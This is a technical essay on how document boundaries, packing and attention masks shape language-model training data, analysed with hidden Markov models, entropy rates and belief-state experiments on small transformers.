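### One ergodic stream from many sources

The stream is ergodic even though a single coin document is not, because the process chooses between the two coins again after each #. One long sample therefore contains documents from both coins in the right proportions.

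With finitely many hidden states, this follows from how the states are connected. A document can reach its end from any state, and # leads to the possible starting states, from which the source can reach every state that ever occurs. The states are therefore strongly connected, and Travers and Crutchfield note that a strongly connected finite HMM has a unique stationary distribution and that the process it generates from this distribution is ergodic. The mean document length is also finite in this case, because the probability that a document exceeds a given length falls exponentially with that length.

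With infinitely many hidden states, a finite average document length is a separate assumption. The long-run share of time the stream spends in a state is the average number of visits to it per document, divided by the average document length, including the #. This formula makes sense only if the average length is finite.

For the documents that open with a four-token licence notice, the stationary distribution gave the four header states no weight. In the stream, however, the source passes through each of these states once per document, so each has a weight of 1/200 if a document averages 200 tokens, including its #.

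### Starting the stream at a document

A stream that begins at the start of a document is not stationary. With three-toss documents, the probability of # is 0 at positions 1 to 3 and 1 at position 4, and this pattern repeats every four positions indefinitely. The average of this probability over the first n positions approaches 1/4 as n grows.

Processes of this kind are called asymptotically mean stationary. In Schönhuth's *The ergodic decomposition of asymptotically mean stationary random sources*, a process has this property if the average probability of any event over the first n starting positions approaches a limit as n grows. These limits define a stationary process called the stationary mean. For a document stream, the stationary mean is the same stream read from a random position.

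A stream that begins at a document start is asymptotically mean stationary. We can obtain it by opening the stationary stream at a random position and keeping only the cases in which the preceding token was #, which amounts to conditioning on an event. Schönhuth points out that such conditioning preserves asymptotic mean stationarity but not stationarity. He also notes that an asymptotically mean stationary source is ergodic exactly when its stationary mean is.

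The property is useful because it makes long-run averages behave as they do in a stationary process. *The Almost-Sure Ergodic Theorem*, a chapter of lecture notes, proves that time averages converge under this property alone. The proof cuts the infinite sequence into non-overlapping blocks and shows that each block is well behaved. In a marked stream, the documents already form such blocks.

Gray and Kieffer (1980), in *Asymptotically Mean Stationary Measures*, extended a central theorem of information theory to these processes. The extended theorem implies that an ideal predictor's average loss on one long sample of an ergodic stream approaches the entropy rate, whether the sample starts at a # or in the middle of a document.

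One can also shift the stream by whole documents instead of by tokens. Nieuwenhuis (2013) proved that random points on a line, such as the times of events, are asymptotically mean stationary under shifts in time if and only if they are so under shifts from one event to the next. Timo and colleagues proved a similar equivalence for their streams, provided no word is the beginning of another.

The two views share this property but can give very different averages. If half the documents have 10 ordinary tokens and half have 1,000, a random document is equally likely to be short or long, but a random token has a 99% chance of being in a long one. The belief η0 uses the proportions among documents, because a reader at a # is about to start a random document. A reader who starts at a random token in the stream needs the proportions among tokens instead.

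The distinction also explains how the reader's uncertainty can rise in the middle of a stationary stream. For three-toss documents, the average uncertainty about each successive token is 1, 0.954, 0.926 and 0 bits, and it returns to 1 after the #. The theorem that h(ℓ) never rises applies to a reader who starts at a random position in the stationary stream, so the ℓ-th token may fall anywhere in a document. The rises appear when all the documents are aligned at their first tokens.

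### The entropy rate of the stream

Let H(D) be the entropy of a document, including the uncertainty about its length, and let m be the average number of ordinary tokens in it. A series of M independent documents has entropy M × H(D). The stream contains exactly the same information, because each # shows where to cut. The series takes up about M(m + 1) tokens when M is large, so the entropy rate is

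h = H(D) / (m + 1)

Timo and colleagues prove this for finite lists of words where no word is the beginning of another, and credit the case of independent words to Nishiara and Morita. Ending every document with # guarantees that no document is the beginning of another, because # appears nowhere else in a document. Without that guarantee, their theorem gives only an upper bound.

A theorem about Markov chains leads to the same formula. *Entropic Equilibria Selection of Stationary Extrema in Finite Populations* (2015), a paper on population dynamics, cites the theorem, which states that the entropy of a random path from a state back to itself is the entropy rate divided by the state's stationary probability. For the causal state just after a #, such a path generates one document, and the stationary probability is 1/(m + 1).

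For the three-toss documents, H(D) is 1 + 0.954 + 0.926 = 2.880 bits, and # adds nothing because its position is certain. The entropy rate is 2.880/4 = 0.720 bits per token. This is less than the 0.811 bits of a toss whose coin is known, because every fourth token is predictable. The entropy rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how much harder restarts make prediction.

### What a restart costs

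A better measure compares the reader with someone who is told at each # which coin is in use. The informed reader's loss on three tosses is 3 × 0.811 = 2.434 bits, so not knowing the coin adds 0.446 bits per document, or 0.149 bits per ordinary token. This extra loss recurs at every restart, because what the reader has learned about one coin is of no use for the next.

| Tosses per document | Cost per document (bits) | Cost per toss (bits) | Entropy rate of the stream (bits per token) |
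|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.189 | 0.189 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.446 | 0.149 | 0.720 |
| 10 | 0.837 | 0.084 | 0.814 |
| 20 | 0.968 | 0.048 | 0.819 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.010 | 0.813 |

The extra loss per document is at most 1 bit, the reader's initial uncertainty about the coin, and in longer documents it is spread over more tokens. With a million equally likely authors and documents of 1,000 tokens, the extra loss is at most 0.02 bits per token.

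If the bag holds coins with every possible heads probability, the extra loss per document from not knowing which coin was drawn grows slowly and without limit as documents get longer. For documents of 1,000 tosses, it is about 4.4 bits, or 0.0044 bits per toss.

When the length of a document is uncertain, the reader also has to predict where the # will come. Suppose again that a document ends with probability 1/4 before each toss. The average is still three tosses, but the uncertainty about the length adds 3.25 bits per document, more than the 2.78 bits for the tosses. The entropy rate rises to 1.51 bits per token. If the documents consisted only of 0s, only their length would be uncertain, and the general formula would reduce to the one Marzen and Crutchfield give for renewal processes, the entropy of the gap length divided by one more than the average gap length.

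For short documents with unpredictable endings, most of the extra loss from restarts may come from the boundary token, #. Measurements on real data should therefore count the loss on # separately from the loss on the tokens after it.

### Is the fit empty?

One can write any collection of finite documents in this form by giving every possible opening its own hidden state. The state for opening w emits token x and moves to the state for wx with the probability that a document beginning with w continues with x. It stops with the probability that a document beginning with w ends there. This HMM reproduces the collection exactly. Riechers and colleagues acknowledge the general point when they write that HMMs with infinitely many hidden states are "as expressive as any class of data generators".

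The objection is correct that claiming an HMM exists for single documents has no empirical content. The same is true of stationary processes, since one can always group their infinite pasts into causal states. If this made the theory worthless, the theory would be worthless even without restarts.

The number of openings that share a predictive state can be informative, as can the arrangement of the beliefs if few openings share one. With three tosses per document, grouping only reduces 15 openings to seven states, but with 20 tosses it reduces 2,097,151 openings to 211 states, because only the position and the number of heads matter. A list with a separate state for every opening would achieve no such reduction and couldn't be used to predict what follows an opening that isn't on it. In Mess3, nearly every opening may lead to its own belief, but the beliefs lie in a triangle and three small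 matrices generate all of them. Whether the predictive states of natural language have a comparably compact description is an empirical question.

Every stream has an HMM that generates it, but not always one in which every # leads to the same belief. If the last words of one document help to predict the first words of the next, no choice of hidden states will make # a complete reset. The premises are therefore compatible with any collection of documents, but not with every stream. They also imply that changing the text before a # should not change an ideal predictor's forecasts after it.

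### Documents without an average length

The distribution of document lengths can have such a heavy tail that the average length is infinite, even though every document ends. The source of 0s separated by runs of 1s, where the distance from one 0 to the next is at least k with probability 1/k², is close to this case. If we treat each 0 as a boundary, the average distance between boundaries is 1.64 tokens. If the probability were 1/k instead, the average would be infinite.

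The belief would still reset to η0 after each boundary, and the reader would return to it infinitely often. But the average wait between returns would be infinite, and the share of boundaries among the first n tokens would fall towards zero, roughly as 1/ln n. No stationary distribution would exist, so there would be no stationary stream with infinite pasts to classify. The formula for the entropy rate would also fail, because it divides by the average length. Marzen and Crutchfield exclude this case by assuming a finite average length.

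The exclusion matters little in practice. A training set has a longest document, so its average document length is finite. If we cap the 1/k law at a million tokens, the average is 14.4 tokens. The average is also finite for any finite HMM whose documents always end.

Even when the average document length is finite, a few very long documents can dominate any average over tokens. Under the capped law, only one document in ten has ten or more tokens, but about half of all tokens belong to documents longer than 2,000 tokens. The stationary distribution exists, but a sample may have to be far longer than a million tokens before its averages come close to the stationary averages.

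## Unmarked boundaries, cut documents and related documents

A # resets the belief to η0 only if it appears at every boundary, the reader can see it, and the text before it is unrelated to the text after it. The choice of η0 also assumes that the reader starts each document at its first token. Training data often break these conditions because of the documents themselves or how engineers fit them into windows.

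### How engineers fill training windows

The traditional method puts an end-of-document token, which serves as #, after each document and joins all the documents into one long sequence. It then cuts the sequence into windows of fixed length, regardless of where documents end, so most windows begin and end in the middle of a document.

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling*, objected that slicing breaks up many documents that would fit whole in one window. Their alternative, best-fit packing, cuts only documents longer than a window. It then puts each document or piece into the window with the least free space that can still hold it. On web text, this needed less than 0.01% more windows than slicing. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes best-fit packing into windows of 8,192 tokens, and *Olmo 3* (2025) uses it in the training stage that extends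 the model's context. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also describes packing documents so as to cut as few as possible.

Engineers also have to decide whether a token may draw on other documents in its window. *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026), a paper on models of patient records, treats this as a separate decision from what to put in the window. Transformers draw on earlier tokens through attention, and a document mask blocks attention between documents. DeepSeek-V4 uses such masks in pretraining, unlike DeepSeek-V3. Olmo 3 uses them when extending the context, but Freeburg (2026), in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, notes that Olmo 3's released scripts for the main training stages don't switch them on. Masks slow a model only slightly. In a test on one processor, the Tamil-language model in *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) ran about 2% slower with them.

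The company Reflection used both packing methods for its open-weight model Beam. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), pretraining used sliced windows of about 16,000 tokens. The engineers first cut long documents into window-sized pieces, at different points each time the data repeated, and then shuffled the pieces. In a later stage they kept documents whole and discarded those that were too long. Both stages used document masks.

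### Windows that open in the middle of a document

A random token is more likely than a random document start to belong to a long document. If a stream contains equal numbers of 100-token and 900-token documents, a random token has a 90% chance of belonging to a long one, compared with 50% for a random document start. The document around a random token has 820 tokens on average, compared with 500 for a random document, but only about 410 of those 820 tokens are still to come.

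If the short documents are forum posts and the long ones are reports, these chances are also the right starting weights on the two sources. Using the 50% weights at a random token would add at most 0.53 bits to the total expected loss, and using the 10% and 90% weights at the start of a document would add at most 0.74 bits. A reader who starts at a random token also needs a different belief within each source, because the middle of a report is unlike its title page.

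Sliced windows suit the classic theory better than windows that begin with a document, because the cuts fall at effectively random points. Each window is therefore a sample of the stationary stream, so the stream's stationary distribution is the right initial belief, and an ideal predictor's average loss can't rise with position in the window.

A single network that reads sliced windows without masks can learn both starting beliefs and when to use each, because a # comes just before each document start but not before the arbitrary start at the beginning of the window. If documents average 500 tokens, a window of 8,192 tokens contains about 16 document starts and one arbitrary start.

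Document masks can remove this difference. In Beam's pretraining, the end token appears only at a document's true end, and the loss excludes the first token of the next document. This suggests that the end token belongs to the document it closes, in which case the mask hides it from the next one. Position numbers also restart at each boundary. The network then receives the opening of a document and a piece cut from the middle of one in the same way, with nothing before them. Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, confirm that in their masked training the end token could appear only at the end of a sequence.

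The network then has to work out from the text itself which kind of start it has. If a fraction r of the pieces begin where a document begins, the right initial belief is

η = r η0 + (1 − r) ηmid

where ηmid is the belief for a random point inside a document. For example, suppose long Z1R documents always begin in S0, and half of the pieces begin at the start of a document and half at a random point in the cycle. The initial belief over (S0, S1, SR) is then (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). Compared with a reader who knows which kind of start it is, this adds 0.585 bits to the total loss at document starts and 0.333 bits on average at random points.

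The fraction r depends on document length. Freeburg counts 283,267 tokens in *Moby-Dick* without its chapter headings, or 35 pieces of up to 8,192 tokens, only one of which begins where the book does. If all documents were like this, r would be about 3%, and a predictor at a true start could have up to 5.1 bits of extra loss. A start token at the beginning of each document, visible to the predictor, would remove the ambiguity.

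These cases need a different initial belief, which the theory allows. The mistake would be to assume η0 for every piece.

Engineers can also avoid arbitrary starts by repeating text. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) tests a method in which a document cut off at the end of one window starts again from its first token in the next. Every window begins at the start of a document, but the report warns that the early tokens of long documents get extra weight. This changes η0 slightly. In the stream of 100-token and 900-token documents with 8,192-token windows, long documents would make up about 52% of openings instead of 50%.

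### What a missing beginning costs

An ideal predictor's forecasts depend only on what came before, so cutting off the end of a document doesn't make them wrong, but cutting off the beginning removes information. Ding and colleagues analyse this loss with a simple source whose first token is a fair random bit. Each later token copies the first with probability p > 1/2 and otherwise takes the opposite value. They compare a model trained on full sequences with one trained on sequences missing their first token.

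In this version of the mixture of two coins, the first token identifies the coin. Take p = 3/4 and suppose the first token is a 1. The model trained on full sequences puts all its weight on the right coin and gives another 1 a probability of 0.75. The other model was trained only on tosses, so it treats the first token as a toss. It puts 3/4 of its weight on the right coin and gives another 1 a probability of 0.625.

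The mistake adds 0.051 bits of loss at the second token. Over an endless document, the extra loss totals log2(1/p), or 0.415 bits. With p = 0.55, the extra loss at the second token is only 0.006 bits, but the total is 0.86 bits because the effect lasts for hundreds of tokens. Ding and colleagues likewise find that the extra loss always fades, and that it fades more slowly when p is low.

Cuts can do more harm in real text than in this example, because later tokens may never repeat the missing information. Ding and colleagues show a Python program cut between a variable's definition and its use. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the concern was cutting records of an AI system using software tools, because these records typically define the tools and the format for calling them only at the beginning.

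Cutting also affects what a network can learn. The theory's ideal predictor is given a model of the source, but a network has to learn one from the windows. If cuts fall every W tokens, starting at a random offset, two tokens d apart in a document end up in different windows with probability d/W, if d < W. With 8,192-token windows, the network loses about 24% of the examples of a dependency that spans 2,000 tokens, and all examples of one that spans 10,000.

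Ding and colleagues trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on sliced and best-fit windows. Best-fit packing improved reading comprehension by 4.7% in relative terms and reduced statements that contradicted or went beyond the given text by up to 58.3%. The developers of Qwen3-Coder-Next tested models on repairing software bugs after training on about 73 billion tokens, and obtained these averages:

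| Method | Documents cut | Similarity to the correct repair | Empty answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slicing | 30.2% | 16.7% | 38.9% |
| Restarting the cut document | 17.8% | 17.2% | 35.8% |
| Padding instead of cutting | 0% | 16.9% | 34.4% |
| Best-fit packing | 0% | 17.8% | 36.3% |
| Best-fit, with over-long documents split | 0% | 20.2% | 25.0% |
| Best-fit, with over-long documents dropped | 0% | 20.8% | 24.3% |

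The Qwen report concludes that avoiding cuts steadily improves performance. Its results support this only weakly, because the first four methods differ by about one point in similarity and the report gives no error margins. How the methods handled documents too long for any window made a larger difference.

### Boundaries that the reader has to infer

Some training inputs contain no boundary token. In *Screening Is Enough* (2026), a paper on a new attention mechanism, the end-of-document token is only a prediction target. The network learns to predict it after a document's last token, but its next input is the first token of the following document. The paper's controlled comparison of attention mechanisms uses no document masks, because several fast implementations don't support them. The networks in that comparison therefore receive joined documents with neither a token nor a mask to separate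 them.

We can describe such a stream by removing # and including its effect in the matrices for the other tokens. If no document is empty, the matrix for token x becomes

T(x) + T(#) T(x)

When boundaries are unmarked, a token x can appear because the current document continues with x, or because it ends and the next one opens with x. The process is still an HMM, and the stream is stationary and ergodic when read from a random point. But the reader usually can't tell which of the two events happened, so they no longer get the reset that # provided.

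Suppose the coins have heads probabilities 1/4 and 3/4, and before each toss there is a 1% chance that a new document begins and its coin is drawn again. If the weight on the 3/4 coin is b after one toss, it is 0.99b + 0.005 before the next. A head then multiplies the odds of the 3/4 coin by 3. However many heads come up, the weight never rises above about 0.9975, because the coin may have just changed.

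The same 1% allows the reader to recover when the coin does change. After a very long run of heads, a run of tails has this effect:

| Tails in a row | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the 3/4 coin | 0.9975 | 0.978 | 0.923 | 0.791 | 0.554 | 0.292 |

A reader who thought the coin could never change would need 100 tails to undo 100 heads. Possible restarts also help a reader who began by giving the true coin zero weight, since that weight becomes 0.005 before the next toss instead of staying at zero.

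The reader still recovers more slowly than with a #. If a new document uses the 1/4 coin after a long run of heads, the expected loss on its first toss is 1.59 bits, compared with 1 bit for a reader who has seen a #. Over the whole stream, where documents average 100 tosses, not knowing the coin adds at most 4.5 bits per document, compared with at most 1 bit when boundaries are marked. But the reader of the marked stream also has to predict the #, which adds about 8 bits per document. Marking boundaries can therefore increase the total loss even though it makes the tosses easier to predict.

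The change-point problem in statistics is to find when a source changes. McTague and Crutchfield (2006), in *Automated pattern detection*, studied a version of it within computational mechanics. They started with a string and several finite automata, each of which accepts some sequences and rejects others, and asked which stretches of the string belong to which automaton. They wanted to find the boundaries between regular regions in cellular automata, which are grids whose cells all change by the same local rule.

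Their ideal method finds every longest stretch that some automaton accepts. It may need to look arbitrarily far ahead, and its running time can grow with the square of the string's length. They also construct a filter that reads from left to right with finite memory and labels each symbol immediately. When the current automaton forbids the next symbol, the filter emits special symbols until it has resynchronized to another automaton.

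For example, the Golden Mean Process never emits 11, and its mirror image never emits 00. In the string 00101011, the Golden Mean Process can produce the first seven symbols but not the eighth, and the mirror image can produce everything from the second symbol on. If there is one boundary, the new document may therefore have started at any symbol from the second to the eighth, but a filter that reads from the left detects the change only at the eighth. McTague and Crutchfield point out that a second filter, reading from the right, can recover the overlap when no more than two stretches overlap at any point.

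A next-token predictor can't read a sequence from right to left, so it too may detect a boundary late. But it only needs a belief about the current state, not the boundary's location, and the matrix above averages over all possible boundaries. It can also use probabilities, whereas a filter that recognizes only forbidden sequences could never distinguish two coins with different biases, because both can produce every sequence.

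In real text, the opening of a document may reveal the boundary even without a special token. Freeburg studied a related question by deleting chapter headings from books and measuring trained language models' loss on the prose that followed. In *Moby-Dick*, the deletion raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's loss by 0.0335 nats per byte over the first 16 tokens of a chapter. The effect shrank to 0.0009 nats per byte between tokens 257 and 1,024, and was undetectable after that. Assuming four bytes per token, the extra loss adds up to roughly 13 bits per chapter.

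Part of this may come from losing the titles' words, which can hint at what follows. To avoid this problem, Freeburg separately tested twelve books whose headings were bare labels such as "CHAPTER IV.", and still found higher loss in all five models. Writing a heading as a plain line instead of with formatting symbols did not detectably change how much the models gained from distant context. An ordinary line of text can therefore help a model at a boundary, although chapters of one book are much more closely related than separate documents.

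### When neighbouring documents are related

Even a visible # doesn't reset the belief to η0 if the previous document helps to predict the next. The rows of T(#) then contain different starting distributions, so the belief after # depends on the belief before it.

Suppose each document consists of three tosses and uses the same coin as the previous document with probability 0.9. If we see three heads and know nothing else about the stream, the # lowers the weight on the 3/4 coin from 27/28 to 0.871. With independent documents, the weight would fall to 0.5. If the document had contained two heads and one tail, the weight after the # would have been 0.7.

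We can measure this leftover dependence by the mutual information J between all the text before a boundary and the document after it:

J = H(D) − H(D | all earlier text)

J is the number of bits that an ideal predictor saves on an average document by remembering earlier ones. In the coin example, remembering only the latest document saves 0.13 bits. Remembering more documents can save more, but never more than 0.446 bits, the average number of extra bits needed to encode a three-toss document without knowing the coin. The entropy rate of the stream becomes (H(D) − J)/(m + 1). Although the documents are not independent, the stream is still stationary and ergodic when read from a random point, as long as the sources still mix over the whole stream.

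Whether neighbouring documents are related depends largely on how engineers order them. If engineers thoroughly shuffle a huge collection, each document is nearly independent of the one before it, even when many documents cover the same subjects. Zhao and colleagues also tested windows filled from a single collection, such as Wikipedia or the code site GitHub. In these windows, a reader who has recognized computer code before a # should still expect code after it.

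Packing can create dependence between originally independent documents. Suppose a window is just large enough for one 900-token document, one 100-token document and their end tokens. With equal numbers of each, best-fit packing puts one of each in every window. If the long document comes first, the reader knows that the next one is short, which is 1 bit of information that a random order would not provide. If short documents are forum posts, the reader also knows the genre. A predictor could learn this pattern, but it would be useless outside the training windows.

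Other researchers have deliberately placed related documents next to each other. Shi, Min and colleagues (*In-context Pretraining*, 2023) used a retrieval model to find similar web pages, then ordered 235 million documents so that neighbours were similar and each document appeared only once. They trained models with 0.3 to 7 billion parameters on windows of 8,192 tokens. Compared with random order, this ordering raised average accuracy at classifying texts from examples in the prompt from 66.0% to 71.3%, and the average reading-comprehension score from 37.6% to 43.2%. It did not improve performance at answering questions from memory.

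*Structured Packing in LLM Training Improves Long Context Utilization* (2023) reports that a similar method consistently improved long-context prediction in models with 270 million parameters.

J alone can't explain these gains. Shi and colleagues also tested their models on randomly ordered documents, where J is close to zero, and they still predicted better than models trained in random order. An ideal predictor adapted to related neighbours would have done slightly worse there, because its predictions would have relied on a connection that wasn't present. The models probably did better because training on related documents gave them more practice at using distant text.

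### What a document mask hides

A document mask makes the prediction of each token depend only on that token's own document. If documents are independent and the input includes every #, the mask doesn't help an ideal predictor, which would ignore earlier documents anyway. If documents are related, the mask increases the predictor's loss by J bits per document. When the input has no #, the mask supplies the missing boundaries from the engineers' records, but it can't restore the beginning of a cut document.

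Zhao and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens and scored them on separate documents. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower values are better. The last two columns give average scores for the models with 8,192-token windows.

| Training windows | Perplexity, 2,048-token windows | Perplexity, 8,192-token windows | Classifying from examples | Reading and using retrieved text |
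|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random documents, no mask | 9.17 | 9.07 | 62.4% | 29.6% |
| Documents from one collection, no mask | 8.83 | 8.85 | 66.0% | 30.0% |
| Similar documents, no mask | 8.55 | 8.29 | 69.5% | 34.5% |
| Document mask | 8.41 | 8.08 | 71.2% | 33.2% |

The largest effect was on computer code from GitHub, where masks reduced perplexity from 7.50 to 5.01, or by 0.58 bits per token, with 8,192-token windows. The unmasked networks saw an end token between documents, so an ideal predictor would have reset its belief there. The gap therefore measures how far these networks fell short of the ideal, and is not evidence against the account of marked boundaries.

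Zhao and colleagues looked for the cause by joining two unrelated documents with an end token between them. In the unmasked models, 45% to 52% of the attention from the second document went to the first, even 256 tokens after the boundary. This is consistent with distraction, but the amount of attention doesn't measure how much the first document changed the forecasts.

Later results generally favour masks for unrelated documents. *KORMo* (2025), a report on a Korean model, gives an average benchmark score of 44.48% with document masks and 43.38% without, in a test on English text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) also finds lower loss with masks on ordinary web documents. In the same paper, however, leaving attention open helped considerably for collections of related news articles and for web pages in the order a crawler found them, but only when the training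 data were repeated. This pattern is roughly what one would expect from J, although the need for repetition suggests that learning also matters.

A masked network processes each document as a separate finite history, so the document's predictive states apply directly and the network doesn't have to learn a reset. In Beam's pretraining, the loss excludes predictions of each document's first token, so the network isn't directly trained on what η0 implies for that token, and η0 affects the loss only from the second token onwards.

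## What experiments on trained networks show about document starts

The packing experiments compared average losses and benchmark scores, from which we can't tell whether a network's internal activity follows the beliefs of an ideal predictor. To find out, researchers train small networks on HMMs they designed, for which they can compute the correct belief after any sequence of tokens.

### Recovering beliefs from activations

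Shai and colleagues trained one four-layer transformer on Mess3 and another on the Random–Random–XOR (RRXOR) process. RRXOR repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. At each position, every layer of these networks produces 64 numbers, called activations, which depend on the tokens up to that point. Shai and colleagues computed the right belief for every possible input and fitted a linear map from activations to beliefs.

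For Mess3, the map turned the final layer's activations into a close copy of the predicted fractal. A map fitted on 20% of the data gave an equally good copy on the rest. When the beliefs were shuffled among the inputs, the map sent every activation to the centre of the triangle, so the regression alone doesn't produce a fractal.

RRXOR is a stricter test because many of its beliefs give the same forecast for the next token. A reader who starts at an unknown point in the cycle gives 0 and 1 even odds for the first bit, and again for the second, whatever the first bit was. These beliefs differ only in what they imply about later bits. Shai and colleagues found the RRXOR beliefs when they combined the activations of all layers, but not in any single layer. Distances between the beliefs recovered from the network matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, and distances between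 next-token forecasts with an R² of 0.31. (R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a fit to another explains.) The comparison probably favours beliefs somewhat, because the researchers fitted the map to beliefs, not forecasts. But for both processes, the error of the fit fell along with the loss during training, so the fitting alone doesn't explain the result.

The figure of 0.95 mostly describes beliefs that a reader holds before synchronizing. Of the 36 RRXOR beliefs, 31 are transient. The other five are recurrent, and each is certainty about one of the five hidden states. Only 10 of the 630 pairs of beliefs consist of two recurrent beliefs.

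According to the paper's appendix, each sequence had ten tokens and began in a hidden state drawn from the stationary distribution. The appendix mentions no boundary token. If there was none, the first activation depended on one token, and no activation corresponded to the initial belief η0. The experiment therefore tests whether a network follows the transient beliefs that develop from a stationary start, but not whether it represents η0 or can learn a different initial belief.

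One could test the second point by starting every RRXOR sequence with the first random bit of a cycle. The matrices would stay the same, but a reader who knew the starting point would always know the state, so there would be five possible beliefs instead of 36. A network trained on these sequences should represent only those five.

Two later papers use designs that include the empty history. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) again uses ten-token Mess3 sequences and considers predictions from zero to nine earlier tokens. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) puts a boundary token at position zero and pairs each activation with the belief held just before the next token, so the activation at the boundary token should represent η0.

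### Loss compared with the calculated curve

Riechers and colleagues compared a network's loss at each position with h(ℓ), which they calculated by averaging over the beliefs a reader can hold at that position, as in the earlier Z1R example. For the Even Process with a stationary start, there are four such beliefs. In two of them, the reader is sure the process is in state A or sure it is in state B. The other two occur when the reader has seen only 1s, one for an even number of 1s and one for an odd number.

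| Position | Only 1s, even number (0.918 bits) | Only 1s, odd number (0.811 bits) | Sure of A (1 bit) | Sure of B (0 bits) | h(ℓ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.918 |
| 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.874 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0.792 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0.770 |

The entries are probabilities, and the column headings give the uncertainty about the next token under each belief. The number of 1s before the first token is zero, which is even.

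Small transformers were trained on several ergodic sources, including the Even Process and the Simple Nonunifilar Source, on a context-free source of matching parentheses, and on a mixture of two coins. In every case, the loss at each position approached the calculated curve as training went on. Larger transformers trained on mixtures of different sizes, some with many coins, also reproduced the initial rise in loss on a fair coin and the approach to the 1/(2ℓ) law.

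Each sequence began with a boundary token, so the loss on the first real token measures the network's forecast from the initial belief η0, and the experiment directly tests that belief's consequences. If the Even Process always started in A, the first two values of the curve would be 1 and 0.5 instead of 0.918 and 0.874. All the average curves in the paper fall or stay level, but the theory also predicts some that rise, such as 0, 0, 1 for Z1R started in S0. Reproducing a rising curve would be better evidence that a network had learned a special start.

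Riechers and colleagues repeated the experiment on the mixture of texts about Mr. Dursley and Mr. Wonka with recurrent networks, which have no attention and carry a set of numbers forward from token to token. These networks reached nearly the same loss as the transformers at every position, which supports the claim that the loss curve depends on the data and not on the type of network.

### What the boundary token supplies

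When Riechers and colleagues left out the boundary token in the coin experiments, their transformers failed to fit the first few positions "even approximately". They suggest that the token serves as an attention sink and contributes a vector, which makes it easier for the network to treat early and late positions differently.

There is also a simpler explanation. Their transformers used rotary position encoding, which lets attention depend on the distance between two tokens but doesn't number the positions. If the input is a run of heads with no boundary token, every position starts with the same activations. Attention takes a weighted average over the current and earlier positions, with weights that add up to 1, so the average is also the same at every position. The rest of the layer applies the same function at each position, so the activations stay identical across positions through every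 layer, and the network must give the same forecast after one head as after 100. But if the coin comes from a bag in which every bias is equally likely, the probability of another head is 2/3 after one head and 101/102 after 100.

A boundary token removes this limitation. If an attention head spreads its weight evenly, the boundary token gets 1/2 of the weight after one toss and 1/101 after 100, so the network can compute the number of tosses from that weight. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in large models. When the input is one token repeated from the start, the special treatment of the first position disappears in Llama and Mistral models. Earlier researchers attributed this disappearance to identical activations under rotary encoding.

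The failure without a boundary token therefore reflects a restriction on what this kind of transformer can compute. Recurrent networks and transformers that number their positions don't have this restriction. The failure isn't evidence against the theory of prediction, since an ideal reader can count tosses.

### One of two sources in each sequence

Ray and colleagues combined the two approaches by looking for beliefs in a network trained on a mixture of sources. The sources were two versions of Mess3 with different probabilities. Each sequence began with a boundary token, followed by 127 tokens from one source. Both sources use the same three tokens, so no single token identifies the source.

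The belief covers the six hidden states of both sources and has five independent dimensions, whereas a forecast of the next token, which has three possible values, has only two. A linear map recovered the beliefs from the activations after the third of the network's four layers, with an R² of about 0.985 on held-out sequences. For an untrained network, R² was about 0.45. That is high for random weights, but the latest Mess3 token already gives a good deal of information about the hidden state, and an untrained network still passes on information about its input.

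This is good evidence that networks can represent uncertainty about the source together with uncertainty about the state. The researchers point out that a network could instead store the same information as a separate belief for each source plus a set of weights on the sources, in which case the predicted shape would not appear. They also found that the shape emerged most cleanly when the network's initial weights were small.

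The overall R² is a weak measure of document starts because it pools 127 positions. The first three tokens after the boundary are only 2.4% of these, so a network could represent the beliefs there poorly without lowering the overall R² much. A separate R² for each position would show whether this happens.

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) varies the initial belief by drawing a new five-state HMM and a new initial distribution for each sequence. Each sequence begins with a header that encodes the transition and emission probabilities, and the network is trained to output the belief after each observed symbol. As described, the header doesn't contain the initial distribution, so the best a network can do is start from the average of the possible initial distributions, which is uniform. If the target beliefs use the true initial distribution, even an ideal network will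 give different beliefs at the first few symbols.

### Loss by position in real text

Nobody can compute the right beliefs or h(ℓ) for real text, but researchers can still measure how a trained model's loss changes with position. Riechers and colleagues cite a 2020 scaling-law study by Jared Kaplan and others, in which the loss of transformers trained on natural language fell as a power law in position.

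In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured the loss per character of four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On web pages, the loss was still falling slowly after about 10,000 characters of context, with no sign of levelling off. On poems, it seemed to reach a plateau. With more context, the models also became almost certain of a growing share of the next tokens, which accounted for roughly half of the fall in their average uncertainty.

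Scheibner and colleagues discuss two explanations for the long decline. Distant parts of a text may depend on each other directly, or the whole text may share a hidden variable that the reader gradually works out, as in a mixture of sources. They note that the second explanation requires text from a single source to have an entropy of less than half a bit per character, since otherwise the curve should already have levelled off. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026), a paper on a physics model of randomly drawn grammars, attributes the slow decline in such measurements to the reader's uncertainty about the grammar. But it isn't independent evidence for the second explanation, because it assumes that the loss of a reader who knew the grammar would hardly change at these distances.

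These measurements show only imperfectly how documents start. Scheibner and colleagues removed a random number of characters, up to 100, from the beginning of each text, so the measured text may begin after the real opening, sometimes in the middle of a word. For the main curves they used only long stretches of text. Web pages had to contain at least 4,096 tokens, or nearly 20,000 characters, and long pages may open differently from short ones. They also divided long Wikipedia articles and poetry texts into several pieces, so some pieces start partway through the original text.

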